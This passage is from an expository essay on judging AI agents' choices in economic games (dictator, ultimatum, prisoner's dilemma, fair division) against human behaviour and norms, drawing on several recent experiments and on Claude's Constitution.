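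People who knew that ChatGPT was deciding cooperated 49% of the time. By cooperating with them, ChatGPT earned the participant it was playing for an average of 0.49 × 5 + 0.51 × 1 = 2.96 units. Defecting would have earned 0.49 × 8 + 0.51 × 3 = 5.45. ChatGPT's choice lowered that participant's payoff by about 2.5 units and raised the other player's by about 4.5. A cooperation score would count this as generous, even though the payoff ChatGPT gave up belonged to the participant.

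An agent can be loyal to one side and still consider the other. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation "without representing their interests". An agent following this rule would not lie to the car buyer, but it would not lower the price for the buyer's sake.

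### What people find appropriate when a model decides

Paweł Niszczota and Elia Antoniou measured the public's norms directly in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*. Their 2,658 participants rated actions on a four-point scale from very inappropriate (−1) to very appropriate (1). They earned a bonus if a rating matched the most common answer in their group, so the ratings reflect what people believe others find appropriate, not just their own opinions.

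The first experiment, in September 2025, used a representative British sample of 1,153 people. Half of them rated how appropriate it would be for a person to choose each of eleven divisions of £10 in a dictator game. The other half rated the same divisions when the person had delegated the decision to a language model. Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice. However, participants rated eight of the eleven divisions, from giving nothing to giving £7, as less appropriate when the model made them.

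The second experiment, a month later, used the ultimatum game with a representative American sample of 1,505 people. Participants rated how appropriate it was to reject offers, rather than the offers themselves. One group considered offers between two people, another considered offers from a model to a person, and a third considered offers from a person to a model.

| Amount for the other player, out of 10 | Dictator's gift, if a model gives it | Rejecting the offer, if a model proposed it | Rejecting the offer, if a model rejects it |
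|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10* | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.17* | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.21* | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 5 | −0.20* | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12* | +0.12* | +0.05 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15* | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17* | −0.01 |

*Change in the average rating when a model takes the role instead of a person. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The paper's first table gives −0.010 for a gift of 0, but its confidence interval and the regression both indicate −0.10.*

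Participants had no clear objection to a model rejecting offers on someone's behalf. They found it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than from a person, but more appropriate to reject an offer above half if it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want a model to be ungenerous when it alone decides, or so generous that it is unfair to the person it represents.

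The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is less direct, because nobody rated the generous offers themselves. The first half could also be explained by some participants disliking the delegation itself, since ratings fell almost as much for an equal split (0.20), which nobody would call stingy, as for a gift of £4 (0.21). The changes are also modest, as neighbouring points on the rating scale are 0.67 apart.

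The ratings are still higher for the model that gives half than for one that copies the human average. But they come from two rich Western countries, cover only two games, and do not always match behaviour. In an experiment by Borthakur, Diep and Plaks that Niszczota and Antoniou discuss, people rejected low offers more often when they came from an AI than when they came from a person, and high offers less often.

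### Dividing things among other people

Loyalty is less of a problem when a model divides things among other people and has no stake of its own. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave ten such problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked for the fairest division. Each model answered each problem 100 times, and Hosseini and Khanna compared the answers with those people gave in a 2007 study by Herreiner and Puppe.

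What counts as fairest depends on the criterion. In one example, the first person values items A, B and C at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each | Criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 35 and 35 | *Equitability*: both get equal value |
| A | B | 45 and 40 | *Envy-freeness*: neither prefers the other's share |
| A | B and C | 45 and 65 | *Maximin*: the worse-off person gets as much as possible |
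| A and C | B | 80 and 40 | *Utilitarian welfare*: the total is as large as possible |

*Four divisions of three items. The first two leave an item unused.*

The third division is not envy-free, because the first person values B and C together at 55 and A at 45.

People chose divisions that gave everyone equal value much more often than the models did. In one problem, a perfectly equal division was the most common human answer, at 32.6%. GPT-4o gave it once in 100 answers, and the other three models never did. Models more often produced envy-free divisions or *efficient* ones, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

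The gap was also large in a problem with three people, three items and 5 units of money. One way of handing out the items gives them values of 45, 40 and 45, so giving all the money to the second person makes everyone equal. Humans proposed this solution 55.1% of the time, GPT-4o 8% and Gemini 2%, while Claude and Llama never proposed it. Giving the money to the third person instead produces values of 45, 40 and 50 and removes all envy, because that person would otherwise prefer the first person's item. Only 12.7% of humans chose this.

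Hosseini and Khanna then had the models pick from a menu of the most common human answers. GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal division in more than 60% of its answers to each of five problems, and Claude did so in more than 70% for all but one. Gemini and Llama hardly ever chose it. GPT-4o and Claude had therefore mostly failed to find the equal division rather than rejected it. The models' explanations support this, as they often describe handing out items one by one to whoever values them most, a procedure that rarely leads to equality. Even when told to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o produced an equal division only about 17% of the time, and the other models did worse.

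When the two models chose from a menu, both picked perfect equality more than 80% of the time in the problem where 32.6% of people had proposed it. The figures are not strictly comparable, because people had to come up with their own answers, but the models did not reproduce the human distribution in either version of the test.

Hosseini and Khanna describe the differences as a lack of alignment with human values. That description is fair, but differing from people does not make the models' answers worse. In the example with two people, both prefer the envy-free division (45 and 40) to the equal one (35 and 35). In nine of the ten problems, another division was better than the most equal one for at least one person and worse for none. An adviser who recommends the more efficient division departs from the most common human answer but has a good argument for it. The four models date from 2024,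 so newer ones may handle the arithmetic better.

### People play differently against AI

Most human baselines come from people playing other people. In an early comparison by Brookins and DeBacker, listed in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. Figures like these don't measure how a person would treat GPT-3.5.

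The experiment in which ChatGPT made choices for participants measured that difference. Its 2,905 players decided separately how to play with a partner who chose personally and with one whose choice ChatGPT made, except in groups where they could not know who had made the choice.

| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
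| Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperating in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Average ultimatum offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

*Results from* *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. *In the stag hunt, cooperating pays best if the partner also cooperates.*

A human partner received the payoff in both columns, so the drop cannot come from people thinking that a machine has no use for money. Dvorak and colleagues estimate that the choices people made when facing an AI-controlled partner lowered average payoffs by 6%. Participants who did not know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT played much as they did with people, so the right baseline may depend on whether people know that an AI is involved.

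Conversation can remove the difference between how much people cooperate with an AI and with another person. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Cooperation with GPT-5.2 was 49% when the players could not communicate and 84% when they could chat once before each game. With a chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, although this difference was only marginally significant. The experiment had no group in which two people played without chatting, so it does not show whether people would have cooperated less with the AI than with each other under that condition.

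Similar cooperation rates can also come from different strategies. Among players who could chat every round, an estimated 40% used tit-for-tat against a person and none did against GPT-5.2. Unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy against GPT-5.2, at 40%, compared with 15% against a person. Anwar and Georgalos caution that defections were too rare to separate these strategies clearly. GPT-5.2 seldom defected first, so its partners had little to retaliate against.

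People may also expect different things of an AI than of a person. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) used a game won by whoever picks the number closest to a set fraction of the average pick. Perfectly rational players who expect others to be rational too all pick zero. People picked zero more often against language models than against other people. Of 11 who explained that choice, six mentioned the models' ability to reason and four expected the models to cooperate.

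Data on how people treat each other are still the right comparison for judging whether a model treats a person as another person would. But they poorly predict how that person will treat the model, and therefore how an agent's choices will turn out for its user.

### Arguments for and against a human standard

If models are measured against human behaviour, the public does not have to trust a developer's idea of good behaviour. Researchers can observe how people play economic games, others can repeat the measurement, and a company cannot rewrite the results when its model does badly. Because people share many habits of fairness, they can also roughly predict what a model will do if it behaves as they do.

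Evaluators still have to choose which people and which experiment to compare a model with. Grech and colleagues estimate that students who are paid for every choice give about 20 percentage points less than non-students who divide imaginary money. A company could make the same model look generous or stingy by choosing between those groups. Naming the baseline before the test would prevent this, but it would not show that the chosen group behaves well.

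The main objection is that people often behave badly by their own standards. A model that matched human behaviour in the dictator game would give nothing in more than a third of games. *Claude's Constitution*, written mostly by Amanda Askell with substantial parts by Joe Carlsmith, does not treat human practice as the upper limit for Claude's ethics. Askell and Carlsmith do not want to force those ethics to fit human flaws, and they ask Claude to avoid even the white lies that many people accept. One of their reasons is that Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others. Populations also behave differently, so a model that copies one may depart from another.

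Defenders of a human standard can answer that it could be based on people's judgements instead of their behaviour. People give 28% on average but rate an equal split as the most appropriate, so their judgements are more demanding than their behaviour. Researchers can measure those judgements as openly as they measure gifts and report them separately for each population, so the norm need not be left to a developer. Such ratings are a better starting point than average behaviour for deciding how a model should act.

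The participants were judging the use of somebody else's money, so their judgements do not establish what an agent owes its user. Niszczota and Antoniou compare delegation to self-driving cars. People agree that a car should sacrifice its driver if this saves more lives, but would not want to own such a car. Similarly, someone may approve of agents that split money equally but prefer one that doesn't when the money is their own. Researchers could find out how common this is by asking the same people to rate a split as observers and then to instruct an agent dividing their own money.
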